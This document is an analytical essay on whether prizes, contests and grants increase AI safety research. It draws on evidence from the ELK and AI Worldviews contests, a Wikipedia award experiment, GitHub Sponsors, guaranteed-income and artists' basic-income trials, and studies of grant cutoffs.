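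Some of the prize's value came from getting people to read good posts, and had little to do with writing. One reader said it had raised their standards "a smidgeon" but had definitely led them to read more good posts. Another had already read two of the last five winners, and read one more and half of another after seeing the announcement. CEA thought its weekly email digest did this better, since about 700 people opened each issue, well above the average number of views for posts announcing the winners.

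A commenter noted that they had suggested a year earlier that CEA use randomisation to measure the prize's effects, but CEA had not done so. CEA could have isolated the effect of receiving a prize by drawing lots among finalists whom the judges rated about equally. It could have isolated the effect of offering one by announcing in advance that only some months, chosen at random, would carry a prize, though authors might then have held posts back until a prize month. CEA instead planned to try contests on set topics and prizes for new authors. It had launched a creative writing contest that September, and its first impression was that the contest had generated much more engagement than the standard prize.

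### Contests that ask for new work

An offer effect should be easier to see in a contest with a set question and a deadline, because few people would have answered that question by that date unprompted. Four contests in or near AI safety had this form. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked for solutions to its problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), which is how to train an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited people to suggest new areas for it to support, mostly outside AI, and Smith announced the winners in *Cause Exploration Prizes*. The same funder ran a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews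 Contest*). AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports on the fourth, which asked how AI might come to do philosophy well or give wise advice.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Money | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| Cause Exploration Prizes | over 150 | 4 prizes, 20 honourable mentions, $200 for each good-faith entry | about $110,000 | about $730 |
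| AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | 6 prizes | $225,000 | $1,667 |
| Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy | 90 | 4 prizes, 10 runner-up prizes | $25,000 | $278 |

Contests that offered more money per entry did not consistently draw more entries, and they differed so much in subject and publicity that comparing them shows little. Each ran only once, so the counts can't show whether interest would have lasted. It did not last for the AI Alignment Prize, whose entries fell from over 40 to ten. In their announcements, Smith, Schukraft and AI Impacts mention no survey of what entrants would have done without the contests, and ARC does not appear to have published one. Smith thanked entrants who had sent feedback and said that Open Philanthropy might later publish what it had learned.

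Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample ARC had already described. Hardly anyone would write up a proposal in that form without being asked, so most of the 197 proposals probably would not have been written without the contest. It is less clear whether the contest led to more thinking about alignment overall, since entrants who already worked on alignment may have put a different alignment problem aside. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people had sent in 30 distinct proposals by 14 January, and eight of them shared $70,000. The other 167 proposals arrived later, most of them presumably before the 15 February deadline. Either the deadline or the news that eight people had already won could explain the increase.

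ARC ran the contest mostly to find people it might hire, as the forum post *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explained to potential entrants, so it cared less about the proposals than these counts suggest. One participant later recalled that many junior researchers used the contest as their first chance to test whether theoretical alignment research suited them, that people held weekend retreats about it, and that for two months it was one of the main things they discussed at meals. The participant found the effect on the wider community hard to judge. If the contest brought even a few people into the field, their later work may be worth more than all the entries, but nobody seems to have traced what the entrants did next.

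Contest organisers sometimes also pay for work that their contest cannot have prompted. ARC gave a retroactive prize for an existing idea when it announced the ELK contest. Alongside the AI Worldviews Contest, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its write-up of a forecasting tournament. The tournament had ended in October 2022, five months before the contest opened, and Open Philanthropy had not funded it. Schukraft presented the award as recognition, separate from the contest, and it is not included in the table.

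The wisdom and philosophy contest shows how counting posts can overstate an increase in writing. The judges sent the winners comments and let them revise before publication. Rudolf Laine, who won the $7,000 top prize, published his single essay in three parts, and Chris Leong, who won $4,000, split his entry in two. The two entries therefore became five posts, with little or no extra research. The revisions did improve the work, at least by the judges' standards, since Laine's split answered a complaint that his sections did not fit together. Leong also said that he would run a related project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams try out safety research, but he did not say whether he would have done so without the contest. One judge thought there was very little existing work on automating wisdom, so the contest probably changed the subject of many of the 90 entries, though the entrants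 may not have written more overall.

### Whose hours does a contest buy?

In 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made a quick assessment of whether a very large alignment prize would be worthwhile, and tried to estimate how many hours of research it would attract. The author found little information about participants' hours in studies of prizes, so he used the Millennium Prizes, which reward solutions to seven famous problems in mathematics, as a baseline. He took an existing estimate of a million hours spent on one of the problems, multiplied it by seven, and guessed that an alignment prize might attract a fortieth of that total, or 175,000 hours.

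This baseline attributes every hour spent on the seven problems to the prize. Mathematicians would have worked on at least some of them without a prize, so much of the total is equivalent to deadweight. The author later accepted that the problems' standing among mathematicians made them a doubtful comparison. His colleague Marie Buhl also objected that a large share of entrants would have to be people who were not already alignment researchers, because "otherwise we're just redirecting alignment work towards certain problems". She doubted that money would move the people most worth attracting, who probably earn well already and would give up a lot by switching fields.

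One Cause Exploration entry shows how much of the work submitted to a contest can be work that people would have done anyway. Three people wrote a report on indoor air quality, using research they had begun months earlier for a different project, and received an honourable mention worth $500. One of them estimated that the two who worked on it full time had spent about 220 hours extending, writing and polishing it. Skipping the contest would have saved only about 44 of those hours, because the team planned to reuse much of the writing and would have had to do the rest of the work sooner or later. On these figures, the contest caused a fifth of the work on the entry, and the award came to about $2.30 per hour worked, or $11 per additional hour.

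The author nevertheless thought entering had been worthwhile, because the team had never set itself a deadline for a polished draft. When Open Philanthropy extended the contest by a week, the team used the time to do more research. But the author dropped another project to work on the report and felt burnt out in the week after submitting it. Entering was easy to justify because the author did research as a job. They said they would be unlikely to enter any prize competition in their free time, which is when an independent researcher with a day job would have to do it.

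### The labour in losing entries

A funder sees what it pays out in prizes, but entrants bear most of the cost of a contest. A forum user tried to add up this cost for the Cause Exploration Prizes, assuming 143 entries, 27 hours to research and write each one, and 1.4 hours to judge it:

143 × (27 + 1.4) ≈ 4,060 hours, or about two years of full-time work

The inputs were guesses. The user thought an average entry might have taken anywhere from 15 to 50 hours, which put the total between 1.2 and 3.6 years. At 27 hours an entry, the four main winners together received $70,000 for roughly 108 hours of work, while the other 139 entries averaged about $10 an hour, including the participation awards. The air-quality team spent about eight times the assumed average, so the true total could be well above the central estimate if many entrants were as thorough.

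The field loses these hours only if the entrants would otherwise have spent them on something useful to it, such as an experiment, rather than on watching television. The user who made the estimate acknowledged this. The hours spent on losing entries aren't all wasted either. Other readers replied that two years seemed a reasonable amount of time to spend finding new causes, that the losing write-ups might be useful later, and that 143 people bring a range of perspectives that one person hired for two years could not match. Those arguments are stronger for a contest that collects suggestions than for one that needs a single correct answer, because a failed solution to a technical problem may repeat an error that dozens of other entrants have already made.

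The way a contest divides its money can also affect how hard people work. The air-quality author pointed out that 20 hours spent writing up the team's existing research would have been enough for the $200 participation award. That is 40% of what they won, for about a tenth of the effort. A person who doesn't expect to come near the top therefore has a financial reason to submit something rough. The prize manager replied that this was partly intended, since the smaller awards were meant to help people submit good ideas they had not fully polished. Such a contest may produce many more entries but little additional careful research.

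### An award drawn by lot

The results of these contests can't separate the effect of winning from the qualities that made someone win. An experiment on Wikipedia could, because its awards went to people chosen at random. For *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) worked with experienced editors of the German-language edition to create an award for newcomers, the "Edelweiss with Star". It carried no money and was unlikely to help anyone's career, since most editors use pseudonyms. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus listed the people who had just made their first edits and removed vandals, advertisers and those who had edited only once. About 370 people remained each month, and 150 of them, chosen at random, received the award. The organisers posted it on each winner's page and listed the winners publicly, but didn't reveal that they had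 been chosen at random.

Among the 4,007 newcomers in the study, 42% of winners and 35% of the others were active in the month after the award, a gap of about one additional active newcomer for every 14 awards. Some winners only posted a thank-you note, but when Gallus ignored edits to the award's page and to the editors' own pages, a gap of five percentage points remained. For edits to encyclopedia articles alone, the shares were 36% and 32%. The gap in general activity shrank but lasted for a year. In the fourth quarter after the award, 26% of winners and 23% of the others were active, or about one additional active newcomer for every 33 awards. By the fifth quarter the difference was no longer statistically significant.

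The first month's result is close to a pure effect of receiving the award, because the award was new to the winners and most of the other newcomers did not know it existed. The later results are less pure because winners could receive second and third awards, which the organisers did not give at random. Gallus measured whether people stayed active and deliberately did not count their edits, because some editors save every small correction while others upload a whole article at once. The experiment therefore does not show how much more the winners wrote. She also warned against relying too heavily on one surprising result. She calculated that if only one in 20 hypotheses of this kind were true, a finding like hers would have about an even chance of being correct, and that successful replications would quickly raise that chance.

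Gallus's result and CEA's can be reconciled. Gallus studied newcomers and asked whether they came back at all, while CEA studied authors good enough to win a competitive prize and asked how quickly they wrote. Early recognition may persuade a hesitant person to continue without making an established author write faster. One Wikipedia winner wrote that they had meant to make only occasional corrections but, after the award, were working on their first article. Similarly, Scott Garrabrant said that his prizewinning taxonomy had started him writing publicly.

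The value of being noticed by people whose opinion counts is the part of this result most likely to apply to newcomers to AI safety, but the effect may be smaller for them. A Wikipedia edit can take a minute, so a small push is enough to bring an editor back, whereas a research post can take weeks that a person with a job does not have. The newcomers in the experiment who received no award also did not know they had missed out, but readers of a small forum see who wins a public prize, and some entrants in the AI Alignment Prize became discouraged for that reason. Gallus cites earlier research on Wikipedia by Restivo and van de Rijt, who warned that awards might drive away editors who were not yet established. Her result contradicts them, at least for an award that newcomers took as a sincere sign of appreciation.

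Recognition can also motivate people when it is promised in advance. Gallus describes a field experiment in which the promise of medals increased blood donations, but only when the organisers presented them in public. If research writers respond similarly, a prize's judges and publicity may matter more than its budget. Rethink Priorities reached a similar view from an earlier review of prizes, which had found only a weak link between an award's cash value and its prestige. The air-quality author was delighted with the honourable mention and called readers' appreciation of the report the main reward.

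### Being open to payment and being paid

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offers a way to look at the offer and the receipt of money separately. In May 2019 it launched GitHub Sponsors, which lets individuals and companies pay developers for open-source software, meaning code that anyone may use and adapt. A developer must first sign up, which brings no money by itself, and only about a third of those who did so had found a sponsor by June 2022. Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, used records of about 100,000 users to study both steps. (Their introduction counts 14,892 users who had signed up and 87,310 who had not, but their description of the data gives 9,955 and 46,152.)

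They first compared the two groups before and after the launch, giving more weight to people who resembled those in the other group. After the launch, developers who signed up created 54% more new projects each month, relative to the rest, and also made more code changes and reported more problems. The rise included projects that many other people copied, so it was not all padding. Taken at face value, this is a large offer effect.

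Part of the gap between the groups is probably an artefact of how Conti and colleagues chose them. They did not know when each person had signed up, so they treated someone who joined in 2021 as exposed to the offer from 2019. Anyone who joined in 2021 must still have been active on GitHub that year, whereas the comparison group consisted of people who had been active in early 2018, some of whom must have become inactive since. A gap would therefore have opened after 2019 even if the programme had changed nobody's behaviour. The two groups followed similar trends before the launch, but that does not rule out this problem. A developer with ambitious plans for the next two years also has more reason to sign up than one who is losing interest.

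The second comparison is between developers who signed up and found a sponsor and those who signed up but never found one. It is fairer because both groups wanted to be paid. After their first sponsorship, developers created 16% fewer new projects a month than they otherwise would have. They also reported fewer problems, but the number of code changes they made did not fall significantly. They started more projects than before in the first month, and the decline came afterwards.

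Conti and colleagues interpret this as crowding out, where an outside reward weakens a person's own reasons for doing something. An offer of payment can suggest that the task is unpleasant, or that the payer doubts the person would do it willingly. The researchers also checked whether developers were discouraged because the sums were too small. GitHub at first matched up to $5,000 of sponsorship in a developer's first year, so income from the programme could halve when the matching ended. Output did not fall further at that point.

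A simpler explanation for at least some of the decline is that sponsorship directs developers' time towards existing projects. Many developers promise sponsors something in return, such as priority in fixing faults or an hour of advice, and sponsors usually pay because they depend on software that already exists. Developers who keep those promises will have less time for new projects, even if they care about the work as much as before. Other research on the programme partly supports this explanation. It found that sponsorship increased maintenance and left the creation of new software largely unchanged, although creation fell among developers who were more involved in the community. A further analysis found only a slight and short-lived rise in activity after sponsorship. All the studies found that payment did not lead to a lasting surge of new projects, but their findings differ on whether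 it did any harm.

An independent researcher who receives regular donations may behave similarly. She might correct her earlier posts, answer more questions about them, or maintain a dataset that her donors use. CEA's method would then show longer gaps between her posts, and the money would seem to have made her less productive even if she worked as many hours as before. A one-off prize creates no such obligations, so the decline on GitHub is weaker evidence about contests.

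Small payments may also discourage writing. To explain why she used an award without money, Gallus cites research from 2000 by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini for the claim that small cash rewards often work worse than no cash at all. The contests described here paid most entrants very little for their time. At 27 hours an entry, the $200 participation award in the Cause Exploration Prizes comes to about $7.40 an hour, which a writer could take as a friendly gesture or as a very low wage. The air-quality author worked out the hourly rate and concluded that essay prizes were poor incentives, but was still pleased with the award. Anyone who made the same calculation beforehand and decided not to write would not appear among the entries.

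## When does money add research hours, and when does it only move them?

The hours a payment covers have to come from something else the researcher would have done, whether the rate works out at $7.40 an hour or $50. They are additive, meaning they raise the field's total, if they come from outside AI safety work, such as from a day job or leisure. If they replace AI safety work the person would have done anyway, they are substitutive and the total doesn't change.

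### Where a paid hour comes from

A part-time researcher has about 112 waking hours a week. She divides them between a paid job, her safety research, other safety work such as mentoring newcomers, and leisure or care, which here includes housework and looking after relatives. If her job is outside AI safety, the field can gain hours only from the job and from her leisure and care:

additional safety hours = hours cut from the outside job + hours cut from leisure and care

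The last term is negative if she ends up with more free time than before.

Research hours increase when a researcher takes time from an outside job, leisure or caring for her children. She loses wages for the hours she takes from a job, though the grant may replace them, and she may also lose a promotion or a job she could have returned to. Taking hours from leisure or childcare doesn't reduce her wages, but she gets less rest or someone else has to look after her children.

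If a researcher would have done the same research unpaid, paying her for the hour adds no research. If the hour comes from other safety work, such as mentoring, the payment only moves it, and the field benefits only if the research is worth more than the work it displaces. The same is true of an hour taken from a salaried safety job, unless her employer fills the gap with someone from outside the field.

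Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week in a job outside AI safety and does 8 hours of unpaid research in the evenings. A funder then gives her a grant for 20 hours of research a week, and her employer lets her cut her job to 20 hours. Her research time may rise to 20 hours a week if she stops working evenings, or to 28 if she continues.

| Hours per week | Before the grant | Evening research absorbed | Evening research continues |
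|---|---|---|---|
| Paid job | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Paid research | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Unpaid research | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Leisure and care | 64 | 72 | 64 |
| Safety hours if the job is outside the field | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Safety hours if the job is in the field | 48 | 40 | 48 |

If her job was outside AI safety, the grant adds 12 hours of research a week if the funded hours replace her evening research and 20 if they don't. If the grant pays $1,000 a week, each additional hour costs $83 in the first case and $50 in the second. A progress report would show 20 funded hours either way. If her job was safety work, the field loses eight hours a week in the first case and gains none in the second, although her own project may be worth more than her work for her employer.

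Whether she keeps working evenings probably depends on why she worked only eight hours a week before. If she wanted to spend about a day a week on the subject, she has little reason to continue at night now that she spends two and a half days on it. If eight hours was all her job left her, she may well continue. The free evenings in the first case aren't necessarily wasted, since they may keep her from giving up the following year.

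### Why more money can mean more work or less

Economists split a person's response to a payment into two parts. The income effect comes from having more money. Someone who works only for pay can then work less. The substitution effect comes from a change in what one activity pays relative to another. If research starts to pay $50 an hour, a researcher gives up $50 for every hour she spends on something else, so she has a reason to do more research. A grant tied to research hours has both effects, while money with no conditions has only the income effect.

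Standard theory treats work as a means to income and assumes that people would rather have leisure. Above a certain wage, as *A Work-Preference Model of Artist Behaviour* summarises the theory, they may take a raise as extra free time. David Throsby, an economist at Macquarie University in Sydney, argued in 1994 that artists are different because they like one of the kinds of work they do. Noonan and Woronkowicz (2026), in *Testing the Empirical Validity of the Work Preference Labor Supply Model*, set out his model. An artist gets satisfaction from consumption, *x*, and also from the share of her working time that she spends on art, *L*ₐ. The rest goes to other work. If outside income *V* is added, her budget is:

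*px* = *w*ₐ*L*ₐ + *w*ₙ(1 − *L*ₐ) + *V*

Here *p* is the price of consumption, and *w*ₐ and *w*ₙ are what she would earn by spending all her working time on art or on other work. She must also consume at least a subsistence amount, which can force her into the better-paid work. Outside income makes that minimum easier to meet, so in the model she spends more time on art and less on other work.

In the strong version of the model, the artist wants as much time for art as she can get. Suppose a researcher feels the same way about research. She works 48 hours a week in total, needs $800 a week to live on, and earns $25 an hour in her job and nothing from research, so she spends 32 hours in the job and 16 on research. If someone gives her $200 a week, she can cut the job to 24 hours and raise her research to 24. The eight added hours equal the $200 divided by her hourly wage. A raise has a similar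 effect. At $32 an hour she needs only 25 hours in the job, which leaves 23 for research, whereas on the standard view a raise might have led her to work more hours in the job.

This assumes that she can choose how many hours she works for her employer. If the job is 40 hours or nothing, she works 40 and does research in the remaining eight. An extra $200 or even $700 a week doesn't free any of those 40 hours, because she can't work a shorter week. At $800 she can resign, and her research time rises from 8 hours to 48. A funder who offers such people half of what they need may therefore get no extra research. Smaller sums help only if they can buy time elsewhere, for example by paying for childcare on a Saturday.

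The form of the payment matters for the same reason. A lump sum of $10,000 covers her $800 a week for twelve and a half weeks. If she can take that long as unpaid leave, it adds about 500 hours. If she can't, she may save the money and work as before. A salary replacement is paid on the understanding that she will cut back or leave her job, so it is the surest of the three to add hours to the field, provided that the job was outside it.

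A one-in-four chance of winning $10,000 is worth $2,500 on average, but a researcher who has rent to pay can't sensibly quit her job for it, because she will most likely win nothing. The time for a contest entry therefore comes mostly from evenings and weekends, as it did when Alexander Turner developed his whitelisting idea, or from other safety writing that she puts aside. Evening and weekend work adds research hours, but few people have many of those hours to spare.

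### What people do with money that has no conditions

Trials of guaranteed income isolate the income effect, because recipients don't have to do anything for the money. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) describes the most detailed American trial. Two non-profits paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people chosen at random, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by around 40%. The researchers combined surveys and employment records with a phone app on which people logged their day in 15-minute blocks. At the end, 96% of participants were still answering the main survey.

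Recipients worked 1 to 2 hours a week less than the control group (1.4 hours by the survey estimate). The share who were employed fell by 3.9 percentage points, and individual income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year. Recipients spent the largest share of the freed time on leisure. The diaries ruled out even small changes in time spent on childcare or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly rise.

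So cash alone did not lead these people to take up demanding projects in their free time. But few of them probably had such a project in mind, whereas safety funders choose people who do. Their circumstances also differed from those of most researchers. According to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, only 58% had a job and 57% were parents. *Key Findings*, by OpenResearch, the organisation behind the trial, reports no statistically significant effect on employment or hours among recipients over 30, while those under 30 were about four percentage points less likely to be employed. The researchers call these subgroup results exploratory.

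Even the fall in employment is not settled. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute working paper, covers 30 randomised American pilots and reports that they raised the share of people employed by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Only four of the 30 gave money to 500 people or more, and small trials give imprecise estimates. The share of people employed also doesn't show whether someone cut their work from five days a week to four.

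### Artists who received the same amount

The Creatives Rebuild New York programme paid 2,400 artists in New York State the same $1,000 a month for 18 months between 2022 and 2024. It chose them from 22,620 applications by a lottery that gave better odds to people from marginalised groups. Noonan and Woronkowicz surveyed recipients in their last month of payments and unsuccessful applicants at around the same time. They weighted the answers to adjust for the uneven odds and for differences in who replied.

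Recipients spent 3.9 hours a week more on art than the comparison group and 2.4 hours less on work outside the arts. The share who did any outside work fell by five percentage points. Each extra hour of art cost about $59. At least 1.5 of the 3.9 hours must have come from leisure or from work such as teaching art, rather than from outside jobs. Throsby's model can't be used to tell which, because it holds leisure fixed.

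The result supports the direction of his prediction but not the strong version. Respondents earned an average of about $17 an hour from work outside the arts, a rough figure because reported earnings varied enormously. At that wage, $1,000 a month would have let them give up about 13 hours a week, nearly all their outside work, but they gave up only 2.4. Most of the money must have gone to living expenses rather than to reducing work hours, which is unsurprising when applicants had to be in financial need and 92% reported having no safety net.

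The survey is weaker than the lottery because about 56% of recipients answered it, against 23% of the others, and weighting can correct only for differences the researchers could observe. If artists who had drifted away from art were less likely to open an email about an arts programme, the comparison group's average hours would look too high and the measured effect would be too small. Recipients who felt grateful may have overstated their hours, which would make the measured effect too large.

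### Ireland's pilot

Ireland's experiment paid more per person. More than 8,000 eligible artists applied to its Basic Income for the Arts pilot, and the government selected a quarter of them at random (Ronald 2026, *Ireland is paying artists a basic income in a pioneering scheme*). Those selected received a taxable €325 a week, whatever they produced. A control group of 996 artists answered the same surveys as the recipients every six months, according to Novara Media's *Ireland’s Basic Income for Artists Has Been a Runaway Success*.

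The latest official assessment, Feldkircher and O Donnell's two-year *Basic Income for the Arts* (2025), found that recipients spent 11 more hours a week on their practice than the control group. Creatives Unite's *Ireland* (2025) breaks this down into 5.3 hours making work, 2.9 on research and experimentation, and the rest on other parts of the practice. Recipients also completed 3.9 more pieces of work on average in the previous six months.

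Only about a third of those 11 hours can have come from other jobs. Novara Media reports that recipients cut their non-artistic work by 3.5 hours a week, which leaves 7.5 hours to explain. The gap in hours spent on art also widened over time, while the cut in other work hardly changed. The gap was 3 hours at six months, according to Hot Press' *Early research findings of Basic Income for the Arts pilot scheme*, 8 hours after a year, according to the Government of Ireland's *Arts sector gathers to discuss status of the artist in Ireland*, and 11 hours after two years.

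Some of the missing hours may have come from leisure, care or idle gaps between freelance jobs. Others are explained by a decline in the control group, whose time making art fell over the period to 19 hours a week, compared with nearly 24 for recipients. The share of the control group who had done no arts work in the previous six months rose from 6% to 13.5% between October 2022 and October 2024, while among recipients it stayed between 4% and 5.5%. The money therefore worked partly by keeping artists from cutting their hours.

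Over-reporting could explain some of it too. The artists estimated their own hours before the government had decided whether to continue the scheme, so recipients who wanted it to continue had a reason to give high estimates. Finished works are harder to overcount by accident than hours, but the artists reported those too.

The Government of Ireland's *Basic Income for the Arts* statement says that the payment did not affect how likely artists were to do unpaid work in the arts. This is mildly encouraging for a funder who fears that researchers will stop doing unpaid work in the evenings once a grant starts. But the result covers only whether artists did any unpaid work, not how much, and the artists were not paid by the hour.

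### Where the trials disagree

| Trial | Extra payment per week | Change in hours in other jobs | Change in hours on art | Payment per job hour given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivalt and colleagues | about $219 | −1.4 (all paid work) | no separate figure | about $157 |
| Noonan and Woronkowicz | about $231 | −2.4 | +3.9 | about $96 |
| Ireland, after two years | €325 | −3.5 | +11 | about €93 |

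All three groups cut back a little on ordinary jobs. The freed time went mainly to leisure in the general trial and, it seems, to art in the other two. Some of this difference may come from how activities were classified. According to Good Good Good's *This is what happened when artists received $1K a month*, art counted as work in New York even if it was a personal project that earned nothing. Someone in the trial by Vivalt and colleagues who spent a free afternoon writing a novel would probably have logged it as leisure. Even so, a general rise in such projects would be surprising, since that group spent no more time on self-improvement.

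The rest of the difference probably comes from who received the money. In *Support for artists*, Abbing writes that many artists who receive more income use it to work longer hours rather than to rest, and treats this as a distinctive feature of the arts. Independent safety researchers look more like these artists than like the low-income adults in the general trial, because they have usually chosen the work for its own sake and many support it with other jobs. Nicholson (2024) reports in *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills* that Australian artists earned an average of $54,500 in 2021–22, of which $23,200 came from creative work, $15,300 from related work such as teaching and $16,000 from outside the arts. Part-time safety researchers divide their weeks in much the same way, among research, other safety work and an unrelated job.

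The artists in the trials differ most from safety researchers in their wages. Many people who could do technical safety research could also work as software engineers. For someone who earns $100 an hour, $1,000 a month replaces the pay from at most 2.3 hours of work a week, compared with 13 for a New York artist on $17. Salaried engineers may also find it harder than freelance artists to drop a few hours. On the other hand, well-paid people don't need the first part of a payment for food and rent, so they could use more of it to cut their paid hours. The trials can't show how these differences balance out, and the Irish figure of 11 hours is best treated as optimistic.

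An AI safety grant also comes with expectations that the artists' payments did not. Those expectations should lead the researcher to spend more of the freed time on research, unless they weaken the researcher's own motivation, as some of the GitHub evidence suggested payment might. No randomised trial has tested this on safety researchers.

### Professors who were asked to choose between money and years

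Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, surveyed 4,175 research-active professors at American universities and found that they cared much more about the size of a grant than about its length. "Time" in the title means the years researchers have to spend the money, not the hours in their week. Each professor saw an imaginary grant lasting two to five years, then a longer one lasting six to ten years with the amount left blank, and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive.

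To analyse the answers, Myers and Tham assumed that a grant's value to a researcher is proportional to *A*^γ × *D*^(1 − γ), where *A* is the amount and *D* is the duration in years. If γ were 1, only the amount would matter, but they estimated it at 0.77. For an average grant in the experiment, about $782,000 over three and a half years, this implies that a professor would give up about $57,000, or 7%, to have one more year to spend the rest.

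The professors already had salaries, which averaged about $157,000, and could expect to win other grants, so their answers don't necessarily contradict the artists, who used money to get time. Someone who lives on a grant is employed only for as long as it lasts. Under the professors' formula, $48,600 spread over two years is as good as $60,000 for one year. But an independent researcher with no other income would then have $24,300 a year, and might well have to go back to a job. The professors' answers were also hypothetical, and only about 3% of those invited completed the survey.

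The experience of Irish artists shows how much the length of a payment matters to people who depend on it. When the pilot was about to end in February 2026, 65 recipients said they had come to "build our lives around" it, according to The Irish Times' *‘Enormous distress’ among current arts income recipients after new scheme announcement* (2026). The permanent scheme drew over 10,000 applications for its 2,000 places, according to The Journal's *Four of five applicants for Basic Income for the Arts scheme*. It pays an artist for at most three years in every six and reduces the payment gradually over the last three months. A researcher who expects a similar drop may sensibly keep her job and fit the funded work around it, in which case the added hours come out of her evenings.

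Myers and Tham also asked the professors how they would spend a grant. The professors answered "none", "some" or "a lot" for each kind of spending, so the resulting shares are crude. Other people's salaries came first at 34%, followed by equipment and supplies at 21%. The professors' own salaries came to 18%, a share that rose somewhat with larger grants. A professor who works 50 hours a week and spends 39% of them on research can't easily buy herself more research time, because students still need teaching. So she pays for other people's hours, which add to her field's total only if those people would otherwise have worked outside it.

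### When hours are not what is missing

An independent researcher may also have enough hours but lack something else. If her experiments need more computing power than she can rent, she will spend ten extra hours a week waiting for results or studying questions that need less of it. Paying for the computing might let her produce another paper without adding research hours. Irish recipients used part of their money this way, spending €250 a month more than the control group on things such as equipment, materials and workspace.

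If a newcomer keeps choosing unproductive questions, more time may only let her pursue them further. An hour a week with an experienced researcher could help her more than a grant for ten hours. But the mentor would otherwise have spent that hour on safety research, so mentoring moves research time rather than adding it. The field gains only if the hour improves the newcomer's work by more than it sets back the mentor's.

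Sometimes a researcher has enough hours in total, but they come in blocks that are too short. Suppose she needs 45 minutes to get back into a difficult problem each time she sits down. If she spreads eight hours over four evenings, she gets five hours of useful work. If she works all eight in one day, she gets seven and a quarter. A grant that let her take Fridays off from her job and do her research then, instead of in the evenings, would add no research hours but would increase her useful research time by 45%.

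## What do comparisons with applicants who narrowly missed a grant show?

More research hours don't guarantee more finished work. For scientific grants, economists have counted publications directly, comparing applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed, a method called regression discontinuity design. Large American grants studied this way increased publications very little, while tiny grants in the former Soviet Union more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cutoff.

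### How the comparison works

Suppose a funder scores every application from 0 to 100 and funds those that score at least 70. Applicants who score 95 and 40 probably differ in ability, but those who score 71 and 69 are probably nearly alike, and the reviewers might have ranked them in the opposite order on another day. If output is sharply higher just above the cutoff than just below it, the grant is the most likely reason.

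Say applicants who scored 66 to 69 go on to write four posts each on average, and those who scored 71 to 74 write six. Some of that difference may still reflect ability. If each extra point goes with a tenth of a post on both sides of the line, the five points between the groups account for half a post and leave a jump of 1.5. Funders also sometimes depart from their own ranking. If 80% of the upper group received money and so did 20% of the lower group, crossing the line raised the chance of a grant by only 60 percentage points:

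effect of a grant = jump in output ÷ jump in share funded = 1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5 posts

The comparison is valid only if nobody can precisely control which side of the cutoff an applicant falls on, and if nothing except the grant changes there. If a grant officer raises favourites from 69 to 71, the two groups differ in more than whether they received a grant. The same problem arises if everyone who scored 70 or more is also invited to a workshop. Researchers can check whether the two groups had similar publication records beforehand, but not whether they were equally determined.

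Grant scores seem to be poor at ranking good applicants. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* covers grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research. Among applications in the top 20 percentiles, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in output. Still, each percentile point was associated with a difference of 0.13 publications, so two groups five points apart would differ by about two-thirds of a paper even if the money had no effect. If the grant itself adds only one paper, that difference would seriously distort the estimate, so researchers adjust for the relationship between score and output.

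The result applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff. The comparison can't show whether the strongest applicants would have found other money or made better use of a grant. But a funder deciding whether to make slightly more or fewer grants needs to know about applicants near the cutoff, because they are the ones its decision would affect.

### One more paper for $1.7 million

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied all applications, successful or not, for the NIH's standard research grant, the R01, from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase, which implies that applicants would have published about 14 papers without it. Ordinary regression gave a similar estimate to the method that accounts for selection, so the small effect does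 not depend on one technique.

This doesn't mean that $1.7 million of medical research yields a single paper. Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the market for research money is competitive, so a scientist who loses an NIH grant moves to another source. If so, they compared NIH money with the next best funding. If the rejected applicants raised an average of $1.5 million elsewhere, the two groups' funding would differ by only $200,000, which would be the cost of the extra paper to all funders together. The NIH grant would still add only one paper, because other funders would have replaced most of the money.

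### Five hundred dollars after the Soviet collapse

Soviet scientists had much less support from other sources. Public funding for research collapsed after the Soviet Union ended in 1991. Many leading scientists took posts abroad, and thousands of others left science (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million to support those who remained, and in 1993 his International Science Foundation began giving emergency grants of $500, roughly a year's salary.

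Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, found that these grants more than doubled publications among scientists close to the cutoff. The working paper, Ganguli (2011), gives the detailed figures, which may differ somewhat from the published ones. The foundation wanted to pay people within months, so it used a simple rule instead of peer review. Scientists qualified if they had published at least three papers since 1988 in listed journals and had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992. They also had to declare that they would spend most of 1993 on research, but nobody checked, and many spent the money on living expenses.

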